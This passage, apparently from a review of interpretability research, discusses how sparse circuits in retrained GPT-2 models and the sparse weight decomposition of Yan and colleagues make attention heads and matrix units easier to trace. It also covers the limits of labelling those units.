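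The smaller task circuits contain fewer heads as well as fewer edges. On a test of copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to account for 90 per cent of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. When the researchers ranked heads by their average importance across a whole task, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original on only one task, choosing a year later than a given one. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different examples, which would also make a single label for each head less accurate.

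The method shows which positions exchange information, and the researchers used cross-layer transcoders to find out what that information is. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention connections carried 80 per cent of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", while the original model needed more than 40 heads. This result depends on the transcoders' features being the right ones. The MLP blocks and the calculations behind the queries, keys and values are still dense.

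The researchers didn't measure what share of heads or edges they could label, or replace any of them with a description. The losses in the table come from running the full retrained models. Almost all the weights remain, so a full explanation would be nearly as long as before. It would also describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

### Splitting dense matrices into sparse factors

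Sparse weight decomposition, which Yan and colleagues used to replace the matrices of GPT-2 Small, works directly on the weights. It replaces each matrix with two sparse factors, $A$ and $B$, with a row of new units between them. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the few channels in its column of $A$ and adds a multiple of the result to the few channels in its row of $B$. Researchers can remove a unit and measure the effect, as they would with a neuron. Replacing a single matrix needed little data even in Qwen3.5-27B, but GPT-2 Small is the only model in which Yan and colleagues replaced every attention and MLP matrix.

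The full replacement is much less sparse than the models of Gao and colleagues. It has 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 32 per cent as many as the matrices it replaces, while the sparsest weight-sparse models keep 0.1 per cent. An experiment on the MLP output matrices had about 770 units per layer. If each of the 48 matrices in the full replacement had that many units, and the nonzero weights were divided equally among them, each unit would have more than 700 connections, far too many to read one by one.

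Yan and colleagues proposed labels for six of the 9,208 units in that experiment. They picked units that mattered for comparing years and looked at where each was most active in a sample of 2,048 tokens. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, which is an encouraging match with the task. But the six labels cover 0.07 per cent of the units and weren't tested on whether they could predict activations on new text.

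Single units can have large, specific effects. In one attention head, removing one of the units that form the query changed an attention weight by as much as 0.775. But units that feed the same neuron also interact. Yan and colleagues found broad interactions of this kind before the GELU, so labeling each unit separately would miss part of what the neuron does.

The factors make each matrix easier to trace, but they leave the dense model's residual channels unchanged. Knowing that a unit reads channels 40 and 212 doesn't help much if neither channel has a clear meaning. Yan and colleagues replaced the original matrices with their sparse ones and ran the model on ordinary text, which tests the approximation but not any labels. Describing every nonzero weight in ten words would take about 268 million words.

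The units also may not be unique. Yan and colleagues warn that they can depend on the sample text, the starting point of the search and the number of weights allowed. A second decomposition of the same model might therefore need a new set of labels, even if it predicted text equally well.
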